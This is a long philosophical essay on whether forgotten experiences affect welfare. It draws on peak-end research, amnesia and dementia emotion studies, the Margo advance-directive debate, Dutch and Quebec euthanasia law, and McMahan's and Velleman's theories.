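The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named two measures of how good or bad an episode is. Its *experienced utility* depends on how each moment felt at the time. Its *remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been. The two can differ even when the person has not taken a drug.

One reason is the peak-end rule. People's later judgement of an unpleasant episode tends to follow the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and its length makes little difference. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 4 out of 10 for the first five minutes of a procedure and 8 for the next five, after which the doctor stops. A second patient has the same ten minutes followed by five more at 2.

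| | Total pain (rating × minutes) | Average of worst and last moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten minutes, ending at 8 | 20 + 40 = 60 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Fifteen minutes, ending at 2 | 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |

The second patient had everything the first one had and then some more pain, but by the rule she will remember a milder procedure. (The totals assume that a minute at 8 is as bad as four minutes at 2, which is debatable. But the second patient has more pain on any way of adding it up.)

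Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tried this in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable, but less so than what usually came before. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years.

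The extra minutes did not help the patients at the time, when they only added some discomfort that served no medical purpose. Afterward, the patients had a milder memory and perhaps a better chance that a doctor would catch a cancer early. Since the discomfort was mild and brief, the extra minutes seem worthwhile for most of them, though a patient might reasonably want to be asked first.

Suppose that every patient had received a drug that erased all memory of the procedure. The extra minutes would have had no benefit, and a doctor who added them would have been hurting people for no reason. If only remembered utility mattered, we would have no grounds to object, because no patient would have a memory that could be made worse. That we do object suggests that the extra minutes were also bad for the patients in the actual trial, and were justified there by the better memory they produced.

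### What remembering adds

The same reasoning applies to surgery, where the stakes are much higher. In the British national audit, 41% of patients who reported having been aware under general anaesthesia had moderate or severe long-term harm, such as flashbacks, nightmares or a fear of lying flat. That figure may be too high, because the audit relied on people who came forward and those who were still troubled may have been more likely to do so, but even a much lower one would be serious. Estimates of the share who develop post-traumatic stress disorder run as high as 70%. A patient who was terrified for a few minutes can have nightmares for years, and most of the harm to such a patient may well come from remembering.

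In the audit, 79% of the patients who had been distressed during the operation had moderate or severe long-term symptoms, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. So memory tends to prolong an experience that was already bad rather than turn a neutral one into a bad one, as we would expect if memory affects the size of the harm but isn't what makes it a harm.

This also means that doctors can reduce the later harm without changing what patients remember. Shepherd (2014), in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, proposes telling patients beforehand that they might wake up and what it would be like. One patient in the audit was given a paralysing drug by mistake before his anaesthetic and thought he was dying. The anaesthetist told him at once what had happened. He found this very reassuring and had few lasting effects, although he remembered it all. One case can't show that the explanation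 prevented lasting effects, but it would have been worth giving even if he had forgotten everything an hour later, because it calmed him while he was paralysed.

Blocking the memory is less certain to work, because midazolam may leave implicit memory intact. Glannon warns that an implicit memory of fear could do more damage than a conscious one, because it can make a person panic at things that only resemble the original threat. A patient given midazolam might remember nothing when she wakes up and still be frightened the next time someone puts a mask over her face. She would then be worse off than the second twin, and neither she nor her therapist would know what caused her fear.

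## People with amnesia or dementia

A drug like midazolam interrupts memory for an hour or two, but brain damage can interrupt it for the rest of a person's life. Many people with such damage can still say how they feel, so their reports are better evidence than those of surgical patients about whether someone can be glad or miserable during an experience she will not remember. Dementia, unlike sedation, may also make a person forget what she used to care about, and her family may then have to choose between the wishes she once wrote down and the life she now seems to enjoy.

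### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, helps turn experiences into lasting memories. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied five people with severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The experiment had five steps.

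1. The patients rated their current feelings.
2. They watched 20 minutes of film clips, sad ones on one day and happy ones on another.
3. They rated their feelings again straight afterwards.
4. Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the researchers tested what they remembered.
5. They rated their feelings after the memory test and once more 20 to 30 minutes after the film.

Five patients with amnesia watched sets of film clips, and all of them kept feeling the emotions the clips caused after losing most or all of their memory of the films. One patient recalled no details, while a healthy person recalls about 30 from each set, according to Medical Xpress' *Patients with amnesia still feel emotions* (2010). National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes a woman who cried for several minutes at the sad clips. She stayed sad for well over half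 an hour, although she couldn't remember anything about them afterwards.

Five healthy volunteers went through the same procedure. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports that happiness lasted about as long in the patients as in the volunteers, but sadness lasted longer in the patients. Feinstein and his colleagues think this is because the patients couldn't work out why they were sad. One patient said she simply accepted good feelings, but when she felt very sad she had to find out why. A healthy viewer can remind herself that it was only a film. The psychologist Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested this explanation by giving the patients a reason for their sadness, and she was disappointed that they hadn't.

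Members of the same group then tried the experiment on people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) compared 17 patients with 17 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. The memory test came about five minutes after the films, according to Medical Xpress' *Alzheimer's patients can still feel the emotion* (2014), and the patients did much worse on it than the healthy group. Four patients could recall no facts about the sad films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour after the films, according to the paper's results as quoted in Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains*.

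The paper also reported a correlation of −0.37 between how much people remembered and how sad they were at the last rating, and concluded that patients who remembered less stayed sad longer. But the figure combines the patients with the healthy volunteers. If the patients stayed sad longer for any other reason connected with their illness, the same correlation would appear even if memory made no difference among the patients.

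A later study, *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018), found no such link. Twenty people with Korsakoff syndrome, a form of amnesia usually caused by a lack of vitamin B1, listened to four short stories, each meant to cause anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Half an hour later they remembered very little, but their emotions were as strong as those of 20 healthy people, and the strength of the emotions was unrelated to how much anyone recalled. So there is good evidence that a feeling can outlast the memory of what caused it, but much weaker evidence that losing the memory makes the feeling last longer.

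In 2020, Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues got a similar result with music that the participants had chosen themselves.

| Study | Patients | Healthy comparison group | Source of the emotion | How long it lasted in the patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feinstein and colleagues | 5 with hippocampal damage | 5 | 20 minutes of film | 20 to 30 minutes or more |
| Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues | 17 with Alzheimer's disease | 17 | 20 minutes of film | About 30 minutes |
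| *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* | 20 with Korsakoff syndrome | 20 | Four short stories | At least 30 minutes |
| Reschke-Hernández and colleagues | 20 with Alzheimer's disease | 19 | Two 4.5-minute blocks of music | Up to 20 minutes |

These studies are small. Even if all five patients in a study show an effect, the true share among all such patients could be as low as 55%, by the usual 95% standard. This uncertainty is a problem for a nurse trying to predict how a particular patient will respond, but less of one for the thesis, which requires only that such feelings can occur.

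The 2014 study has a more serious limit for anyone interested in dementia, because its patients were not very ill. Ten had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, from the Danish dementia research centre Videnscenter for Demens. Someone who no longer speaks couldn't have filled in the ratings.

The ratings themselves could also be wrong. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* raises the worry that people with amnesia may describe themselves inaccurately, because many questionnaires ask how they usually behave and they can't remember. "How sad are you now?" is easier to answer because it doesn't ask about the past. Observers in the 2010 study also saw the patients laugh and cry at the right films. A patient who has forgotten the film is unlikely to say she is sad merely because she thinks the researchers expect it.

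The studies show that people who form very few lasting memories still have good and bad moods and can report them. They also show that an event can go on affecting someone's welfare after she has forgotten it. A daughter's visit to her mother in a nursing home is therefore probably not pointless, even if her mother forgets it within minutes, because it can still improve her mother's mood for the next half hour. The studies don't show directly that a forgotten feeling was bad for the person who had it, because the patients were still having the feeling when they reported it.

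### What amnesia leaves behind

The effects of a forgotten event can last longer than a mood. In the best-known example, from the early twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a patient with severe amnesia as they shook hands. She soon forgot the incident, but when he later offered his hand again, she refused to take it. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, she explained that people sometimes hide pins in their hands.

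The patient seems to have had an implicit memory of the pinprick, and her remark about pins sounds like general knowledge that she used to make sense of her own reluctance. But the evidence is thin. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* calls the story an anecdotal report, and it describes a single incident with one patient. It is also hard to rule out that some ordinary memory came back to her when she saw the hand. Later research supports the general point better. According to *Like a rolling stone*, people with profound amnesia can learn whether an experience was good or bad for them and use this learning in their decisions, which helps them form relationships.

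The pinprick was bad for the patient because it presumably hurt and because it left her wary of a doctor for reasons she couldn't explain. Only the wariness required any kind of memory. If Claparède had given her a drug that blocked implicit memory too, she would have shaken his hand the next day, and he could have hurt her again.

Henry Molaison (H.M.) shows how much can survive amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he couldn't recognise the hospital staff or find the bathroom. But *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he kept his personality and general knowledge and could learn new motor skills. He even learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room each day. According to MIT News, he could repeat a string of digits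 immediately after hearing it, but did much worse as the delay grew. He could therefore hold a present experience in mind long enough to talk about it, which may be all the memory premise 2 requires.

Clive Wearing, a British musician, had even more severe amnesia after a virus inflamed his brain. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how he repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake, sometimes adding that his illness had been like death until that moment. Each time, he believed he had just become conscious.

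Wearing sincerely denied in his diary that he had been conscious earlier, although he had been awake and writing much the same thing a few minutes before. His case is an unusually clear example of why later memory is a poor test of earlier experience, because he denied having been conscious rather than just failing to report it, and other people could see that he was wrong. An observer who trusted the diary would have to conclude that he had been unconscious for nearly all of his waking life.

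Servais and colleagues met three more patients like this at a hospital in Toulouse. One, a 45-year-old man, forgot things within seconds or minutes. He said he felt lost and couldn't believe what was happening to him. All three were awake and could describe their surroundings, but they sometimes felt as if they had only just woken up. The researchers suggest that the patients were conscious of each moment but that the link between one moment and the next was impaired. They offer this as a hypothesis, because many people with severe amnesia never report feeling as if they had just woken up.

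The researchers discuss a theory that consciousness evolved as part of the memory system and that the brain uses memory processes to construct each conscious moment. This theory is consistent with the claim that an experience can be bad even if the person doesn't remember it later, because it concerns memory processes that operate during the experience. These patients evidently had enough of those processes left to be bewildered.

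### Bad news that is always new

Memory can add to a harm, as when a patient has nightmares about an operation, but losing memory can also make a harm worse. Suppose a woman with dementia asks when her husband is coming, and a nurse tells her that he died two years ago. She is distraught, but by the next morning she has forgotten the conversation and asks again.

Care staff in *Nurse assistants’ experiences of encountering patients in grief* described patients with cognitive impairment who became sad and angry when someone reminded them of a death. The staff thought each reminder was like a new death notice for the patient, and said this could happen daily. These are carers' observations and don't measure how much the patients suffered. But the film studies suggest that a patient may also stay sad after forgetting the news, when she can no longer tell anyone what is wrong.

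A woman with dementia who keeps forgetting and relearning that her husband has died may not suffer more in total than a widow who remembers, because the memory can hurt the widow at any hour of the day. But grief usually becomes easier to bear as people adjust to the loss, which they can hardly do if they keep forgetting it.

Some people with dementia can remember a death. *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (Okada and Matsuo, 2012) describes two patients who each remembered a close relative's death for a long time, even as their disease got worse. Carers therefore have to find out what each patient remembers before deciding what to tell them.

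If a patient does forget each time, a hedonist will see little reason to keep breaking the news. The nurse could instead ask her about her husband and let her talk. But some people would hate the thought of being humoured like this. If the woman had always said she wanted the truth, however painful, does that wish still count when she can no longer remember having it? Philosophers have mostly discussed this question through a case with higher stakes.

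### Margo and her earlier wishes

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, published a short article about a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She was in her fifties and lived at home with an attendant. She said that she enjoyed reading, but she seemed to turn to pages at random. She painted much the same picture every time in her art class. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

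The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the case famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993) by adding an imaginary detail. In his version, Margo signed a document while her mind was still sound, saying that if she ever developed Alzheimer's disease, she wanted no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Now she has dementia and catches pneumonia. Should her doctors give her antibiotics, which would probably cure her and let her go back to her books and painting?

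Dworkin's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest (summarised in Boniolo 2021, *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity*). *Experiential interests* are interests in having good experiences, such as eating well or watching films, and avoiding bad ones, such as pain. *Critical interests* depend on what a person thinks makes her life good or worthwhile as a whole. She may want to be close to her children or to have done honest work, and not just for the pleasant feelings these bring. If her children only pretended to love her and she never found out, she would have those feelings but would still have missed something that mattered to her.

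According to Dworkin, Margo can't form new critical interests, because she no longer has a view of her life as a whole, but she still has her old ones. A critical interest can be set back without the person noticing, and people have critical interests in how their lives end. Margo thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made. If she was right about what her life was for, living on makes her life as a whole worse, even though she enjoys every day.

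Dworkin's second argument is about autonomy. He thinks we let people make their own choices, including foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own character and values. With dementia, Margo can still want a sandwich but can no longer shape her life in this way, so the choice that deserves respect is the one she made earlier. He accepts that doctors might be unable to bring themselves to let such a happy woman die, but thinks they couldn't then claim to be respecting her autonomy.

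Dworkin goes further than the thesis in the same direction, because he holds that a life can go well or badly by standards that the person no longer remembers. He can seem to oppose the thesis because he lets Margo's forgotten opinions outweigh the pleasures she has now.

### Dresser's defence of the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo. She doubted that most people have the kind of life plan Dworkin describes. Many take things as they come, and it seems odd to give a document so much power to protect a life story that its author may never have thought much about.

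Dresser also pointed out that a healthy person who signs a directive knows very little about what dementia will be like for her. A patient who refuses an operation planned for next week can still change her mind, but someone who refuses future treatment in case she develops dementia won't be able to reconsider by the time she finds out what it is like. Healthy people may also be too pessimistic about life with dementia, as they often are about locked-in syndrome.

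This is a strong objection to directives that rest on a prediction of misery, but a weaker one to directives written for other reasons. A historian, for example, might expect to be perfectly cheerful with dementia and find that prospect horrible. She doesn't want her children's last memories of her to be of a contented stranger, so evidence that dementia patients are happy would confirm her fear.

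Dresser is mainly concerned with the patient as she is now. Margo can still be frightened or comfortable, but she can't feel that her life as a whole has gone as it should, because she no longer grasps that idea. Leaving her pneumonia untreated would take away things she enjoys to satisfy a preference she no longer has. Dresser does not think present comfort should settle everything, but she thinks the law has good reason to protect patients like Margo from their own earlier choices.

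Reversing the case tests both views. Suppose a man once signed a document asking for every treatment that might prolong his life, because he thought it cowardly to give up. He now has advanced dementia, is in pain and terrified most of the time, and doesn't understand why people keep putting needles into him. If critical interests always come first, his doctors should keep trying to prolong his life. Many people who would withhold antibiotics from Margo would not accept this. They may think, reasonably, that old values count for a great deal when a patient is comfortable but that severe suffering can outweigh them. That position requires weighing experiential interests against critical ones, so Margo's happiness has to be weighed too.

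### Patients who can still value things

Dworkin and Dresser both tend to describe a person with dementia as someone who has only pleasures and pains. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that this is wrong about many patients. According to Boniolo, she thought that patients in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease often keep much of their earlier psychology, and that Dworkin had drawn his distinction too sharply.

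Jaworska's main point was that valuing something takes less than Dworkin supposed. A person needs only convictions about what is worth wanting, not a view of her life as a whole or a memory of how it has gone. One sign that she values something is that she would think it a mistake to stop caring about it. Someone who wants an ice cream doesn't mind if the craving goes away, but a father who loves his daughter would be appalled by a pill that would make him indifferent to her. Another sign is that the person's self-respect depends on what she values, so she feels ashamed when she falls short and proud when she doesn't.

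One of Jaworska's examples was a retired academic with memory and speech problems, whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied at a day centre. The man thought the centre's games were beneath him, but he was eager to help with Sabat's research because he regarded it as serious scientific work. He couldn't have given much of an account of his own life, but he knew what he thought was worth doing. A carer who made him play games all afternoon would have overridden his values as well as making him uncomfortable.

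The amnesia research fits this view quite well. Servais and colleagues mention a patient, K.C., who couldn't remember or imagine particular events in his own life but could still reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions. If someone can care about consequences without being able to picture them, it is plausible that someone else can care about honesty or science without remembering when she started to.

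If Jaworska is right, anyone applying a directive should first ask what the patient values now. A woman with moderate dementia who insists on seeing her grandson every Sunday may be expressing a value. If so, her doctors have to consider both her current values and those in her directive, with no obvious reason to prefer the older ones. She may still need carers' help, since a person can know what matters to her without being able to work out how to get it. Jaworska's argument applies less to the last stages of the disease. It is also unclear how far it applies to Margo, because Firlik's description doesn't show whether she cared about painting or just enjoyed it.

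### Whether she is still the same person

Relatives often say that someone with dementia is no longer the person she used to be. Taken literally, this would completely undermine Margo's directive. People can refuse antibiotics for themselves but not for a stranger, so if the woman who signed the directive has been replaced by someone else, it doesn't apply to the new person. Boniolo attributes a view of this kind to Dresser's earlier work. On that view, a person continues to exist only as long as her memory and character are continuous enough, and severe dementia breaks that continuity.

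Boniolo replies that a human being is the whole organism as it develops, including its immune system and heart as well as its brain. Nobody thinks that heart disease turns a patient into someone else, and he sees no reason to treat brain disease differently. But most of us would expect to survive a heart transplant and have doubts about surviving a brain transplant. The brain does seem special, then, and Boniolo needs to say more about why that isn't enough for brain disease to turn a patient into someone else.

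Boniolo is more persuasive about when one person would replace another. Dementia usually develops over years, and nobody has identified a day on which this happens. Some people with severe dementia also have lucid episodes. If identity depended on how well someone's mind was working, the original woman would return for a few minutes and then disappear again. Boniolo directs this objection at Dworkin's approach, but it seems a bigger problem for anyone who holds that the earlier and later patients are different people.

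The claim that Margo is literally a different person from the woman who signed the directive also has consequences that hardly anyone accepts. Her husband would be a widower, and her pension would have to stop. Her fear of dementia would have been a mistake, since the disease was going to happen to someone else. People dread dementia because they expect to go through it themselves. The objection is more plausible in a weaker form, on which Margo is the same person but has so little in common with the woman who signed that the directive has lost some of its authority. Whether these weaker connections also reduce her interest in living longer is a separate question, and memory more plausibly matters to it.

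Even if a new person has literally taken Margo's place, that would not affect the argument for the thesis, because the new person is the one who enjoys the painting and would suffer from the pneumonia.

### What the disagreement is about

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska all think that Margo has a welfare, and none of them says that her pleasures don't count because she will forget them by the evening. Boniolo mentions the view that comes closest to denying that her welfare matters, which is that people with severe dementia have lost their moral status because they are no longer persons. That view needs a further argument that only persons matter, and it is hard to reconcile with a patient who cries at a sad film.

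They disagree partly about what Margo's welfare consists of. A hedonist should want her to have the antibiotics if she is likely to stay happy. A desire theorist has to decide whether her old desires about her life as a whole still count, and how to compare them with her wish for another morning of painting. An objective list theorist might side with Dworkin if the list gives most weight to goods such as achievement and understanding, or with Dresser if it gives a lot of weight to enjoyment and affection.

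Some of the disagreement is about autonomy rather than welfare. Dworkin's second argument would apply even if living longer were better for Margo, because people are entitled to make choices that are bad for them. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and doctors can respect her refusal without agreeing that it is good for her. Similarly, one can think that treatment would benefit Margo and still oppose it, so her directive is not evidence that her present life is bad.

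### The Dutch case

Dutch judges considered the case of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose written wishes and later behaviour seemed to conflict. She signed a request for euthanasia after her diagnosis in 2012 and revised it in 2015. She did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia. But the revised request also said that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and it was unclear what should happen if she could no longer judge this.

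In 2016 she went into a nursing home, where she was often distressed. She said many times that she wanted to die. At other times, when someone raised the subject, she said that it was too early or that things weren't that bad yet. Her doctor concluded that she no longer understood the question and was suffering unbearably, and consulted two independent doctors. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. As the doctor was giving the final injections, the woman moved to get up, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

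A criminal court in The Hague cleared the doctor of wrongdoing in 2019, although a disciplinary tribunal had given her a warning. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the criminal court's decision stand and annulled the warning. It held that doctors may carry out a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose dementia is so advanced that she can no longer express her will. They may consider what the patient meant by the request instead of reading it literally. But they must be convinced that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and they must watch for behaviour that suggests the request no longer applies.

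Dworkin's theory supports following this woman's critical interests, but it is unclear what she had decided. She might have meant that she wanted to die once she was in a nursing home with dementia, or only if she asked for it at the time. Dresser's approach would put more weight on how she was living. Her distress counted in favour of ending her life, and her "not yet" counted against it. For Jaworska, a lot would depend on whether those words expressed something the woman still cared about or a passing reaction to an alarming question. If the earlier woman had literally been a different person, the doctor would have killed a patient without a valid request, because the patient herself had never asked to die.

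The sedative in the coffee is troubling for a different reason, which is that giving it secretly took away an opportunity to see how the woman would respond if told. Telling her might have frightened her, and she would probably have forgotten the explanation soon afterwards, so secrecy may have made her last hour easier. Her movement during the injections is very hard to interpret. It may have been an attempt to resist, or a reaction to the injection by someone barely conscious.

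### Quebec's law and Margo's directive

Quebec has tried to prevent this sort of uncertainty by making people spell out their wishes. Since 30 October 2024, a person there who has received a diagnosis of a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity to consent, such as Alzheimer's disease, has been able to request medical assistance in dying in advance. She must make the request while she still has capacity, with help from a doctor or a specialised nurse practitioner. She has to describe the signs that should later count as the time to act. For example, she might say that she no longer recognises her children. (Canada's federal Criminal Code did not permit such requests when the law took effect, so Quebec instructed its prosecutors not to bring charges over them.)

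When the signs appear, the professionals must also judge that the patient has unbearable physical or psychological suffering that can't be relieved in a way she finds tolerable. If she refuses at that point, they must respect her refusal, even though she no longer has the capacity to make the request. In Quebec, the Dutch patient's remark that it was too early might well have stopped the procedure.

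In both places, then, a contented patient like Margo could not receive euthanasia on the basis of an old document, because she isn't suffering unbearably. Her earlier values must support the procedure, but she must also be suffering now. This is closer to Dresser's position than to Dworkin's, although Dresser might object that carers could relieve a patient's suffering if they tried harder.

The law treats refusing treatment, the case Dworkin imagined, differently. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal of treatment binding, even if the patient isn't suffering. A refusal of life-saving treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must include a statement that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. Any advance refusal stops being valid if the patient has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision.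 The Act doesn't specify whether Margo's happy humming while she paints would be inconsistent with wanting to be allowed to die. Dresser would consider it a good reason to give her the antibiotics. Dworkin would reply that the humming shows she is happy, and that she had never denied she would be happy with dementia.

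## What memory and self-awareness do change

Margo's doctors could agree that she enjoys her days and still disagree about how much she would lose by dying of pneumonia. By next year she may have forgotten this one and stopped caring about most of what she cares about now. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a being loses less by dying when it has such weak links to its future self. Other philosophers hold that a being must be aware of itself over time to have a right to life, or to be capable of having a good life at all. These are the strongest positions that treat memory as important, and each is narrower than the claim that forgotten pain does no harm.

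### McMahan on the interest in staying alive

Death usually harms people by depriving them of good life they would otherwise have had. McMahan points out in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019) that if we measure this loss by comparing the life someone has with the longer life she would have had, the worst time for her to die is just after she begins to exist. He thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably near 28 weeks. A fetus's death at 28 weeks would then be a greater misfortune for it than a teenager's death is for the teenager, which he finds hard to believe.

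McMahan's alternative starts from an argument of Parfit's. Suppose a surgeon moves each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. The man can't be both of them, since they are two people, but he hasn't lost what matters in survival either. Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about our own future because of the relations that normally come with identity, not because of identity itself. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023) counts among these relations remembering an experience, keeping a belief or character trait, and having a desire that one later satisfies. They must also hold within the same working brain, so they don't hold between the man and a perfect replica of him. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these relations can be stronger or weaker.

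On McMahan's account, the strength of a being's interest in a future good depends on how large the good would be and how strongly the being is connected to itself at that later time. He doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would be

interest in living = sum over future years of (good in that year × connection to that year).

In this example, the numbers are invented, every future year is equally good, and the strongest possible connection is 1.

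| | Good years ahead | Average connection | Interest in living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman of 30 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Man with advanced dementia | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The newborn would lose the most life but has a tenth of the woman's interest in living. Suppose each of them needs a treatment today that will save their life but hurt badly enough to cancel out half a good year. The pain is not discounted, because everyone is fully connected to themselves at the present moment, so all three have an interest of 0.5 in avoiding it. The treatment is still well worth it for the woman and the newborn, but for the man the pain outweighs the benefit. If we counted only years, the treatment would be worth it for him too, because he would gain two years and lose the equivalent of half of one. His weak connection to the future therefore makes his present pain more important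 in this decision.

Forgetting alone doesn't make someone's connection to the future as weak as this man's. Henry Molaison had amnesia but kept his personality and general knowledge, and both count as connections.

McMahan goes further in the case of suffering. Suppose someone is about to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while leaving your brain conscious, and will then torture your body. He thinks it would be rational for you to fear the torture, even though your only link to the victim would be that the same brain could still have experiences. He thinks this link gives you a much weaker reason, if any, to care about later pleasures. A patient about to have a painful procedure under midazolam loses far less, so McMahan's account gives her no reason to be calm about the pain.

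### Pain that is still to come

The formula seems to have an ugly consequence. If a newborn is barely connected to the five-year-old it will become, it has only a weak present interest in avoiding an agonising illness at five, and we might conclude that preventing the illness isn't very important.

McMahan argues against this conclusion with a case he calls Suffering Later. A fetus that has just become conscious will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. If they do, it will have a few weeks of mild pleasure and some neutral years, then months of intense suffering that nobody can prevent, and then it will die. The fetus has almost no present interest in avoiding that suffering, yet McMahan believes the doctors should not treat it. The reason not to treat it must come from the interest it would have when the suffering arrived. He therefore suggests that when an existing being is only weakly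 connected to its future, we have less reason to provide it with future benefits but no less reason to prevent its future suffering.

This asymmetry may seem contrived to give the right answers. McMahan tests it with the opposite case, in which a few weeks of moderate suffering now would give the fetus many years of happiness later. He suspects that most people would treat the fetus, even though it has almost no present interest in that happiness. He ends up preferring a weaker asymmetry, on which later benefits give some reason to act even when nobody has a present interest in them.

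The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that the account makes a person's interests conflict over time. He imagines a woman who at 95 will remember her life at 30 but little of her life at 90. At 90 she will need a painful treatment to reach 95. The account seems to imply that refusing the treatment would be in her interest at 90, but that at 30 she should stop her older self from refusing. McMahan replies that the example is impossible as described, because any memories of being 30 that she has at 95 must also have been in her brain at 90. He accepts that such conflicts can occur when someone's values change and then change back, but doesn't find them absurd. Someone in Margo's position might rationally try to prevent a later self from getting what it will want.

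Broome's other objection is harder to dismiss. Looking back, he thinks that dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that if Broome had died then, no adult Broome would have existed to suffer the loss, and that similar reasoning would give us an interest in our parents not having used contraception. This is a fair point about where reasons come from, but people who are sure that a newborn's death is one of the worst things that can happen to it will probably trust that judgment more than the theory. McMahan's argument also largely depends on these people judging that death is not one of the worst things that can happen to a fetus.

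The account has an odd implication for what McMahan calls an "unconnected individual", a being that is never more than faintly connected to itself at any other time. He thinks some animals and perhaps some people with very severe cognitive impairments may be examples. If such a being is miserable in the morning and happy in the afternoon, the happiness doesn't compensate it for the misery, because the afternoon is like another being's afternoon. McMahan still allows the pleasure to *offset* the pain, as one might add up gains and losses across different animals. Anyone who rejects that kind of adding up would find the morning's suffering even harder to justify.

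### Velleman's cow

David Velleman connects self-awareness to how well a whole life goes, not only to death. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he argues that how well a life goes isn't the sum of how well its moments go. If one life begins in deprivation and improves until a peaceful retirement, and another begins blissfully and ends in misery, most people would think the improving life is better, even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly.

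Velleman thinks this is because the value of a life depends on how its events fit together as a story, not because later years count for more. In his example, a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties would probably be indifferent if he knew nothing else. He would care a lot more if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage seem less of a waste if the couple work out their problems than if they divorce and each finds happiness with someone else.

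Velleman thinks that each of us lives both from moment to moment and as someone with a whole life, and that neither point of view takes priority over the other. On his theory, the woman with the dislocated shoulder was badly off while the doctor pulled, even if the pain made no difference to the story of her life.

Velleman then assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care which sequence of experiences it has. He also thinks that nothing can be good or bad in itself for a being that can't care about it. So although the cow has good and bad moments, they don't add up to a good or bad life, or even a neutral one. Death can't reduce a total that doesn't exist, and the cow won't be around afterwards to have bad moments. He concludes that death can harm a person but not a cow.

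Bradley's *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* compares a future in which people torture a cow constantly until it dies with one in which it is happy and free. If the cow's welfare at different moments can't be added up, neither future is better for it, which Bradley thinks can't be right. If Velleman were right, ten hours of pain would also be no worse for such a being than one hour. He could exempt healthy newborns because they will one day be able to care about their lives as a whole. But he couldn't say this about a person with a permanent disability who will never form the idea of a whole life, and nurses wouldn't accept that the length of such a patient's pain makes no difference.

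Bradley argues that some wholes get their value from their parts and others don't. A class of happy children is doing well because each child is, even though the class can't care about anything. In the same way, a cow's week can be good because its days are. A being may need to be able to think about its whole life to benefit from a story of struggle and success, but it can have a longer or shorter run of good days without thinking about them. This seems right, and Velleman comes close to admitting it in a footnote. He allows that if someone spent her entire life inactive and only half conscious, the value of that life would be the sum of its good and bad moments, and it is hard to see why a cow's life should be different.

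Some philosophers think that Velleman was wrong about people too. *A New Well-Being Atomism*, by Hersch and Weltman, defends a version of well-being atomism, which explains the welfare of a life in terms of the welfare of its moments and treats the order of the episodes as irrelevant. Anyone who accepts this can object to Velleman's view of people without relying on any claim about the cow. But on both views, an hour of pain is bad for the being who feels it.

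### Tooley, Singer and Regan on killing and rights

Michael Tooley's 1972 article *Abortion and Infanticide* contains the best-known attempt to base a right to life on self-awareness. According to Tooley, an organism has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is such a self. He argues that rights protect things we can want. If I have a right to my car, you mustn't take it unless I agree to give it up or don't care what happens to it. To want to go on existing, a being must have some idea of itself as something that could go on. A newborn doesn't have that idea, so Tooley concludes that it has no right to life.

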